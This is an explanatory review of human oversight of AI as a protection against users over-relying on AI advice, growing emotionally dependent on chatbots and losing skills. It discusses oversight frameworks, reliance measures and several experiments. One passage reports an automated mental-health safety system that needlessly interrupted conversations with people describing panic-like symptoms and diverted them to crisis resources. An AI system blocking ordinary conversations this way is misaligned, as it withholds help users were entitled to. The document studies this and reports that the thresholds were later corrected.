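# Human oversight as a safeguard against over-reliance on AI and harm to mental well-being

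## What human oversight means and why it is proposed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system, by people who can intervene, to reduce harm from its use. Lawmakers and researchers propose it as a safeguard against many risks, from security attacks to discrimination. Some of these risks are to users themselves, who accept wrong answers from AI systems and lose skills they hand over to AI. Some users also become emotionally dependent on chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language.

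Two invented cases show how different these harms can look. In the first, a radiologist on a night shift reads head scans with an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding and gives its probability. The tool marks nothing on one scan, and the radiologist, who is behind schedule, agrees and signs a report that misses a bleed. In the second, a man who lives alone talks every night to a companion chatbot, one built or used for ongoing social or emotional conversation. Its replies are friendly and none is false, but after some months he has stopped calling his friends.

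The radiologist has over-relied on the AI. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong or harmful output when one could have rejected it, and researchers measure it in several ways. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. If the habit lasts, the radiologist may also get worse at reading scans unaided. This is an example of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because an AI system does the work. The man at home shows emotional reliance, which means turning to an AI system for comfort or help in managing feelings. This is not harmful in itself, but it becomes emotional over-reliance when it turns compulsive, exclusive or damaging to his autonomy. That threshold is hard to define.

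The missed bleed is an error made at one moment, and a second look at the scan can reveal it. But any harm to the lonely user builds up over weeks, and a reviewer who checked every message would find no mistakes.

### Monitoring, intervening and reducing harm

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a detailed definition of human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define it as one or more people monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A radiologist who signs every AI report unread has an oversight role on paper but reduces no harm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study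 of people doing such work, uses much the same definition and similarly notes that legally requiring oversight does not ensure that it achieves its goals.

Gaube and colleagues also require oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to the role and trains them for it. A strict reading of this excludes relatives and most ordinary users. But one of their own examples is automated insulin delivery, where the person wearing the pump watches the glucose readings, compares them with how he or she feels, and can override a dose or switch the automation off. A looser reading, which includes anyone who watches on purpose and can act, fits that example better.

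In the framework, oversight is a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes (or does nothing), and then monitors the result. Monitoring succeeds only if the overseer has the right information, notices the relevant part of it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires a feasible action and a person with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. Oversight can fail at different points in the two cases. The radiologist has the scan on the screen but may fail to notice the bleed. An employee of the chatbot company could notice that a user talks for three hours every night but be unable to interpret this, because the logs do not record whether he used to spend those hours with friends.

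The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases. Senior radiologists and system designers look for recurring errors or declining accuracy, then retrain the tool or restrict its use. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer may order retraining, and a regulator may withdraw certification.

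A chatbot can have similar layers of oversight. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers its therapists' clients an AI coach for use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised the coach over more than 350,000 conversations; three of the paper's five authors work for the company. A second language model reads the client's messages as they arrive. If it finds signs of serious danger, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. Clinicians on the company's staff later review a selection of conversations, and the company changes the system based on their findings. State law is a further layer, and Illinois, Nevada and Utah restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental health care. In Grow Therapy's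 system, the software pauses a conversation before any person has looked at it. Gaube and colleagues' definition allows such automatic support to assist human oversight but not to replace it.

There are also three ways for oversight to be effective, and Gaube and colleagues rank them by how much they demand:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In a chatbot this usually takes the form of escalation, which is passing a conversation or case from the AI system to a person.
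- Error detection means that a person identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. At its best the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

False alarms count as failures of synergy but not of error detection. A suspicious radiologist who rejects half of the tool's correct findings may catch every one of its errors and still leave patients worse off. Synergy is harder to define for the lonely user. The nearest equivalent is an overseer who leaves harmless or helpful conversations alone and steps in only when the habit has begun to damage him, but no scan or later diagnosis can show whether the overseer judged correctly.

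### Who the overseer is

Proposals for "a human in the loop" often don't specify which human. Four common candidates are the user, a professional, a relative or other contact the user has chosen, and the staff of the company that provides the system. One person can hold two of these roles. The radiologist in the example is both a user of the tool and its real-time overseer.

| Overseer | Radiologist reading an AI diagnosis | Lonely user talking nightly to a chatbot |
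|---|---|---|
| The user | Sees the scan, the AI's marks and the patient's history; can look again and reject the output | Sees every message and knows the rest of his life; can stop, set limits or tell someone |
| A professional | A senior colleague sees audited reports and reported discrepancies; can correct a report or restrict the tool | A therapist sees what the client mentions, or the conversations if the service shares them; can raise the matter in treatment |
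| A relative or chosen contact | The patient's family sees how the patient is doing and perhaps the report; can ask for a second opinion | Sees changes in behaviour, or alerts if the service sends them; can ring, visit and offer company |
| The provider's staff | See error rates and logs from many hospitals, if hospitals share them; can retrain or withdraw the tool | See logs, hours of use and automatic flags; can change the chatbot, pause a conversation or refer the user to a support service |

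The user is the only overseer who is always present. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats oversight mainly as a personal capacity to pause, reflect and make a deliberate judgment instead of reacting automatically to convenience or pressure. This suits a setting with no supervisor, but it relies on the person whose judgment is at risk. A radiologist can draw on professional training and check the scan itself, but a lonely user has no such training or independent evidence, and the activity he would have to judge is the one that comforts him.

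A professional has expertise, but what they can see depends on how the service works. On Grow Therapy's system, the treating therapist can read a client's conversations with the AI coach, receives safety alerts, and can switch the coach off for that client. After a safety pause, the therapist decides whether to restore access. Someone who uses a chatbot with no link to a clinic has no such overseer, even if they are in therapy, unless they tell their therapist about it.

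Relatives know the user's life but see little of the conversation. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, build a training exercise around this problem, using a fictional AI companion called NeverAlone for families with children aged eight and over. A dashboard alerts parents to signs of distress, self-blame or intimidation, but doesn't show them the full conversations or the full reasoning behind an alert. The chatbot keeps a child's secrets unless the content crosses a preset safety threshold, so parents depend on the provider's choice of threshold. Lowering it would tell parents more but leave the child less privacy, and trainees debate this trade-off in the exercise.

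The provider's staff can see the most users but know the least about each one. At Grow Therapy, clinicians review conversations selected with the help of automated scores. Safety events come first, the company samples low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and a random sample of unflagged ones serves as a baseline. Sampling by length might well bring the lonely user's nightly talks to a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer would still not know about the phone calls he has stopped making.

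### Why the same proposal covers both harms

Policy documents have for years proposed human oversight as a safeguard against both over-reliance on AI and harm to mental well-being, although the two do not obviously belong together. An early example is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in 2018. The Commission presents this voluntary list as a checklist to guide developers and deployers in putting AI principles into practice.

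The first of the list's seven requirements is titled "Human Agency and Oversight" and has two parts. In the part on agency, the experts ask whether users could come to over-rely on the system and whether the developer has procedures to prevent it. They also ask whether the system simulates social interaction, whether it risks creating human attachment or addictive behaviour, and what the developer has done for users who develop a "disproportionate attachment". The part on oversight covers training for overseers, ways of detecting harmful effects, and a stop button. It also defines three terms that are still in use. A human in the loop can intervene in every one of the system's decision cycles. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social effects, and can decide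 not to use it.

The experts' questions about attachment were far-sighted, since they wrote them more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. They placed attachment next to oversight but did not argue that oversight prevents attachment. A developer can answer the attachment questions with any measure it chooses.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give a more recent grouping in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 specialists for a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks, including "overreliance and unsafe use". This category covers users who trust or humanise AI systems and become emotionally or materially dependent on them, as well as harm from using AI inappropriately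 in a critical situation such as a medical emergency. Both the radiologist and the lonely user could fall under it. Deskilling fits less neatly, because the risk of people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" belongs to a neighbouring category, loss of human agency and autonomy.

Over-reliance ranked eighth when experts each named the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by expected severity. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to risks outside their own field. They also suggest that the severity scale may have missed something, and the scale's design lends this some support. Its ten areas of harm included deaths and injuries, financial loss, damaged infrastructure and loss of privacy, but not loneliness, mental illness short of physical harm, or lost skill, so a low score is weak evidence that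 the harm is small.

The same experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to over-reliance. Across most risks, they judged users to be among the most exposed and gave them at most moderate responsibility for dealing with the problem. They assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which is hard to reconcile with any plan that makes the user the chief overseer. Large companies seem more concerned about other risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest firms, found that five risks made up more than half of those the firms acknowledged, and over-reliance was not among the five.

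In their October 2026 training framework, Prégent and Grinbaum attach 119 practical measures to the seven requirements of the 2020 list. Eight of them fall under the heading "Limit Over-reliance and Deskilling" and together address all three harms. Under these measures, an organisation should state when users ought to question or verify AI outputs. The interface should discourage hasty approval and should not penalise users for rejecting a suggestion. The system should enforce human participation in decisions at high-impact points in professional work. It should also detect signs of "excessive psychological or emotional dependence" and then activate safeguards.

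In the last two measures, Prégent and Grinbaum require human involvement in professional decisions but leave the detection of emotional dependence to the AI system, without assigning a person to it. Elsewhere in their list, human moderators take part in decisions about high-risk content and user bans, and signs of an acute personal crisis lead to escalation to a support service. Those measures are for emergencies, and someone who is lonely every night might never trigger them. There is also no evidence yet that the measures work. Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in eleven training sessions, where they gathered informal feedback on the exercises but did not measure what participants had learned.

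### The argument in five premises

None of these documents lays out in full why oversight should protect people from over-reliance. The reasoning behind the proposal can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Users over-rely on AI systems.
2. This harms their judgment, their skills or their well-being.
3. Users often cannot notice it themselves.
4. An overseer can notice it in time.
5. The overseer's intervention does more good than harm.

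If all five conditions hold, human oversight protects users from over-reliance. Each condition may hold for the radiologist but not for the lonely user, or the reverse, and may hold for only one kind of overseer.

Premise 2, that over-reliance does harm, needs careful application to chatbots because much emotional reliance on them may be harmless or useful. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, distinguishes use that is a bridge to human support from use that replaces it and prevents human connection entirely. Its warning signs include repeated disclosures of crisis and sustained avoidance of human relationships. A provider can find the disclosures in its logs, but the avoidance happens outside the chats.

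The Delphi study supports premise 3, that users often fail to notice, with opinion more than proof. One participant wrote that over-reliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another thought that generative AI is so nearly accurate that people stop being suspicious of it and are then caught off guard by its large errors. The premise also limits who can be the overseer, because if the lonely user cannot see that his habit has become harmful, he cannot catch it in time. Relying on self-oversight therefore assumes that users can notice, perhaps with training or a well-timed prompt. If they can often notice unaided, they have less need for a second person to oversee them.

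Premises 4 and 5 are the most disputed. Scult and colleagues question whether an overseer will notice problems in time, citing vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Better AI makes this harder because its errors are rarer. They conclude that clinicians should focus on cases flagged by software instead of trying to read every output, but oversight then depends on the software flagging the right cases. Gaube and colleagues add that professionals who work with AI may gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee it, so a radiologist who can catch the tool's errors this year may be less able to do so in five years. They still accept premise 4, but argue that organisations have to create the conditions for it by providing suitable interfaces, enough time and continued training.

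The claim that intervention does more good than harm faces different objections. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can add their own errors and biases. A badly designed arrangement can also make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Monitoring a chatbot user means that somebody reads, or could read, what the user wrote in confidence. A user who is cut off by an overseer can also switch to an unsupervised chatbot. Scult and colleagues concede that this is possible in theory, but say that in their experience clients see the advantages of a supervised tool.

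An example from Grow Therapy's own records could support both sides. Human reviewers found that its safety system was needlessly interrupting conversations with people who described panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis resources. Staff adjusted the thresholds, and the company's later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger.

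## Over-reliance on AI advice

The argument for oversight starts from the premise that users over-rely on AI systems. Researchers have tested this mostly with advice on tasks that have a right answer, such as diagnosing a patient or solving a puzzle, because they can then tell when someone has accepted wrong advice. Their experiments support the premise, but the reported rates of over-reliance range from about 7% to about 80%, partly because researchers count it differently.

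### What counts as over-reliance

A person who makes an error with an AI system has over-relied on it only if they were able to reject its output. The radiologist who agreed with the tool about the night-shift scan over-relied on it if they would have spotted the bleed on an ordinary reading without the tool. If the bleed was too faint for any radiologist to see, agreeing with the tool was a mistake but not over-reliance.

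*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, what a person does with its advice. People can distrust a tool they have to use, or think highly of one because it usually agrees with them. Most of the experiments collected ratings of trust, confidence or similar impressions, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

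A radiologist who consults an AI tool on every scan and catches each of its mistakes uses it frequently without over-relying on it. Complacency means checking a system less carefully as one comes to trust it. It makes over-reliance more likely, but a complacent radiologist makes no error as long as the tool is right. Sensible delegation is harder to separate from over-reliance. It means accepting outputs unchecked because the errors a check would prevent don't justify the effort. Someone can have good reasons for this policy and still accept a mistake that a check would have caught.

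*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. In an error of commission, a person adopts a wrong output without evaluating it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The radiologist on the night shift made an error of omission, since the tool marked nothing and the radiologist looked no further. It would have been an error of commission if the tool had marked a harmless shadow as a bleed and the radiologist had reported a bleed.

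Experiments capture errors of commission better than errors of omission. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered alone before they saw the AI's advice. This records what each person thought beforehand, but it also makes them examine the case independently, and omission errors arise when people skip that step. A radiologist whose screen shows the AI's marks from the start is not made to examine the case independently first, so these experiments may understate omission errors in ordinary work.

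### Two measures of reliance

A rise in overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, because an AI system may correct many of a person's errors while introducing a few new ones. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes two rates to measure reliance. The person answers, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The rates cover only the cases in which taking or refusing the advice determines whether the final answer is right.

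- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people who were wrong switch to a correct AI. The formula is: cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the final answer was right ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people who were right resist a wrong AI. The formula is: cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

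An ideal user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who accepts every piece of advice scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. Over-reliance therefore lowers RSR, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice, lowers RAIR.

Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. Under an older method, any wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used the older method and ten used the newer one. Schemmer and colleagues object that the older method cannot distinguish following the AI from happening to agree with it. But their own two rates miss the harm done when the AI confirms a person's mistaken hunch, which may lead the person to stop looking.

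The measures also require a known correct answer, which most conversations with a companion chatbot lack. If the lonely user asks whether an old friend still wants to hear from him, nobody can check whether the reply is correct, or whether he was right before he asked. The experiments on advice are therefore much better evidence about the radiologist's over-reliance than about his.

### Physicians and persuasive citations

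*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) applied both measures to 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it had used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their original choice. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and the physicians received no feedback.

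Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The paper's totals imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 |

When the physicians were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR, 64.3%). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (RSR, 64.6%). They neither accepted all of the AI's advice nor ignored it. Under-reliance lost them more correct answers than over-reliance did, since they missed 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up only 17 right answers after wrong advice. They also gave up six right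 answers that the AI had agreed with, which over-reliance cannot explain but second thoughts or slips may.

The physicians' decisions varied with whether they thought the cited passages supported the AI's answer. When they thought none did, they switched to correct advice in only 34% of cases (17 of 50) but resisted wrong advice in 92% (23 of 25). When they thought at least one did, they switched to correct advice in 77% of cases (93 of 121) but resisted wrong advice in only 35% (8 of 23), giving up a right answer in the other 15.

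Apparent support is associated with 43 more correct final answers per 100 disagreements in which the AI is right and the physician is wrong, and 57 fewer per 100 in which the physician is right and the AI is wrong. The gains exceed the losses if the AI is right in more than 57/(43 + 57), or 57%, of these disagreements. In this study, it was right in 171 of 219, or 78%.

This calculation assumes that apparent support caused the whole difference, which the study cannot establish. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations. Every answer came with some, and the physicians rated the cited passages after seeing the AI's answer. They were told to judge the passages regardless of whether the answer was correct, but a physician who already found a wrong answer plausible may have rated its passages as more supportive for that reason.

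The 35% figure also rests on small numbers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. If the true fall in RSR were 40 points instead of 57, the break-even would drop to 48%. With the 57-point fall, it would rise to 73% if abandoning a correct diagnosis were considered twice as bad as failing to fix a wrong one.

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support in the citations and 66% of the others. Judging answers by their citations worked well on average but failed when a wrong answer came with relevant-looking evidence, since a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

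Experiments comparing groups with and without explanations give some support to a causal reading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations based on examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations listing the features behind the AI's answer. The example group's RSR was between 1% and 25% lower than in the group that saw no explanation. This is the same trade-off, but not every explanation produces it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without a written explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

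### An AI that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in which the researchers controlled the AI's errors, which Chanda and colleagues could not do with CORA. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Those with AI access could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half the questions and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each time with a short, confident explanation.

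In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the questions on which people never opened the chat, which were about half of the total. If wrong answers did no harm on those questions, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people did open the chat.

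In the paper's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 79.8% of its wrong answers and 92.7% of its correct ones. Across all three experiments, they followed 73.2% of the wrong answers, rejected 19.7% and answered correctly, and rejected 7.1% but still got the question wrong.

Shaw and Nave describe following the AI's wrong answers as "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. Their data show what people answered but not how hard they thought about it. Participants did not record an answer before opening the chat, and more than half the answers in the group without AI were wrong. Some people who followed a wrong answer would have given the same one unaided, and others may have checked it and found it convincing. The 80% figure is therefore not the opposite of an RSR. The fall in accuracy compared with the unaided group is better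 evidence of harm.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence was not reliably lower among those who had received more wrong answers from it. This bears on the third premise, that users often cannot notice the problem themselves. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice. Higher confidence still went with a better chance of being right, but it was only a weak guide to accuracy.

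People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Self-reported trust is thus a risk factor for over-reliance, though a poor measure of it. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered overall accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told good advice from bad.

Payment and immediate feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because Shaw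 and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, it is unclear which of the two helped.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A person who doubts an AI's answer can accept it, replace it or withhold judgement. A radiologist, for example, can write that a scan is inconclusive or ask a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get nearly all of them wrong.

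In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. People also declined less often with AI advice even when they didn't ask for it. When the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in search engines, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

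People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, when no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

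Marcoccia and colleagues then paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and left the total unchanged when a participant declined to answer. They expected access to AI to weaken the incentive's effect on willingness to say "I don't know", but it did not. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule before every question, the incentive raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. People with AI also asked for its help less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. These figures imply an average loss of about 6 cents a question for people with AI and half a cent for people without it.

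Marcoccia and colleagues offered only a small incentive and gave no feedback of the kind used in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Participants with AI could still do somewhat better when they had a reason to, which is why Marcoccia and colleagues think that AI access reduces people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability. Whether years of such use would also wear down the ability is a separate question.

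### Why the rates differ so much

Rosbach and colleagues' findings among pathologists look reassuring compared with these results. They asked 28 professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), a participant who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold, in line with a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side, in line with a correct AI estimate.

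The rate of 7% is 38 divided by all 560 assessments. Most of these gave no opportunity for this error, either because the AI was right or because the participant had already been wrong. Rosbach and colleagues do not say how many opportunities there were. If there had been 100, the participants would have given way in 38% of them. Applying different denominators to the physician study shows how much this matters:

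| Study | Cases counted | Share in which people went along with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | All 736 decisions | 2% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | All 560 assessments | 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | The 48 in which the physician had been right and the AI was wrong | 35% |
| Shaw and Nave, with payment and feedback | Questions on which people consulted the AI and it was wrong | 58% |
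| Chanda and colleagues | The 23 of those 48 in which a citation seemed to support the AI | 65% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Questions on which people consulted the AI and it was wrong | 80% |

A hospital estimating harm to its patients needs the low rates, which measure how often a decision goes wrong in this way. The higher rates are more useful for assessing an overseer because they come closer to measuring how often the person fails when the system has failed.

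Counting threshold crossings also misses changes that stay on one side of the threshold. A pathologist who lowers an estimate from 60% to 40% because of the AI hasn't crossed 25%. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimates as a weighted mix of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 and 0.44, so the experts gave the AI almost as much influence as their own judgment. On average, this brought their estimates closer to the true values, even though harmful crossings in line with the AI outnumbered helpful ones.

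Harmful crossings were no more frequent under a ten-second countdown, with 19 in each condition, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth (off by 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the countdown). The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 harmful crossings may have occurred because people's estimates vary when a visual task is difficult, not because the AI influenced them.

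Several differences between the studies could explain the remaining variation, but no single experiment separates them. One is expertise, since pathologists and dermatologists know their subject, while few people remember details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. More experienced pathologists also moved less towards the AI. Another is that people who have committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before forming a view. Those who opened it may also have already been unsure. The wrong answers also differed in how convincing they were, because Shaw and Nave deliberately used mistakes that people tend to make anyway. Any of these rates may not apply to professionals at work, since 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used lay participants.

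### When deferring is rational

Critics of this research can object that it treats good sense as a failing, because following a system that is usually right is the best policy even if it leads to occasional errors. The physician study considerably strengthens this objection. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. A physician who accepted all its answers would have done better than the group, which used its judgment and was right 82.6% of the time.

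Even Shaw and Nave's unreliable chatbot was useful on balance. Averaging the results for correct and wrong advice in their first experiment gives an accuracy of about 51% with access to the chatbot, against 46% without. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time (14/(25 + 14) = 0.36). Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

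Marcoccia and colleagues designed their experiments to meet this objection. Their AI was almost always wrong, so deferring to it could not have been an efficient division of labour, and correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. But deferring may still have been reasonable given what participants knew. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no warning that the AI was unreliable on these questions, and no feedback that would have revealed it. Participants whose usual assistant answers most questions correctly would have had some reason to expect the same here, and three newer models that the researchers checked got most of the film questions right. The experiments show that people will defer to an unreliable AI, but not that they will do so despite evidence that it is unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice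 is usually correct.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closer to a test of rationality, because the participants with feedback could discover the chatbot's mistakes. Working alone, they got 64% of the questions right, while the chatbot was right half the time. They still followed 58% of its wrong answers when they consulted it, and their overall accuracy with AI access was 63%, no better than when they worked alone. This suggests that they deferred to the chatbot more than the evidence justified. However, seven questions gave them little chance to learn how reliable it was, and the estimate of their accuracy alone rests on one question per person.

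*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. The framework compares the expected scores of three decision-makers, from highest to lowest: an ideal one who uses all the available information, an ideal one who must follow the AI as often as the real person does but picks the best cases in which to follow it, and the real person. The difference between the first two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The difference between the second and third is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases.

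Suppose the radiologist's tool is right on 90 scans out of 100, and the radiologist rejects ten of its results. If those are the ten wrong ones, every error is caught. If the radiologist picks them at random, about nine will have been correct, and nine of the tool's ten errors will get through. In both cases the radiologist accepts 90% of the results, which looks sensible for a tool that is right 90% of the time. A high rate of agreement with a good system is therefore evidence of neither over-reliance nor careful checking.

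The objection holds for many ordinary users, who may do best to accept the advice of a system that knows more than they do, but it does not support making those users overseers. A radiologist who always agrees with the tool is as accurate as the tool, so the hospital gains nothing from the second reading. An overseer adds protection only by rejecting wrong outputs, so RSR matters more for oversight than average accuracy does. Among the physicians, RSR was lowest when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it.

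## Lasting dependence and loss of skill

The experiments on accepting wrong answers lasted minutes, so they cannot show what happens to someone who uses an AI system every working day for years. That person may come to depend on the system, lose the ability to work without it, or both.

### An act, a habit and a lost skill

Over-reliance can be a single act, whereas a habit of dependence is a settled pattern of turning to the system first or no longer checking it. Neither is the same as deskilling, which affects what the person can do unaided. The radiologist on the night shift could show any one of these without the other two:

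- An act alone: the radiologist always reads a scan before looking at the AI's marks, but skips this step one exhausting night and misses a bleed. A week later the radiologist is as careful and as skilled as ever.
- A habit alone: the radiologist has stopped reading scans first and just confirms what the tool marks. The tool makes no mistakes that month, so no wrong output gets through, and the radiologist would still do as well as before in a test without it.
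- Deskilling alone: the hospital sends all routine head scans to the tool, and the radiologist sees none for three years. The radiologist has had no AI output to accept and has formed no habit, but now reads such scans less well.

Lasting dependence and loss of skill often go together. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how dependence leads to loss of skill: each decision to delegate may be reasonable, even efficient, but together they erode the skill. The paper uses "deskilling" only for the loss of skills a learner once had, and describes this loss as fairly easy to detect because earlier assessments showed competence. A trainee who never learns to read scans alone has no better past performance to compare with, so the missing skill is harder to detect.

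In surveys, frequent use of AI and low confidence in checking answers are evidence of a habit, but people can have both without having lost any ability. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) treats both as signs of deskilling. In its three-wave survey, routine use of AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, while people's confidence in their ability to check answers fell.

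### Bainbridge's argument

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why automation might erode skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run automated industrial processes. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate most of a job and leave the human operator the tasks they could not automate.
2. The operator therefore stops practising the automated tasks in the course of ordinary work.
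3. Skills decline without practice.
4. The operator still has to monitor the system and take over when it fails, which happens rarely but matters a great deal.
5. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with the least practice, and needs more training than before automation, not less.

If an AI tool handles the obvious bleeds, for example, the radiologist is left with the faint and unusual ones, which are hardest for someone who no longer reads many scans. Better tools make the problem worse in one respect, because they fail less often, so the radiologist gets even less practice. But the second and third steps may not hold everywhere, since a tool may leave people plenty of practice or teach them while they use it.

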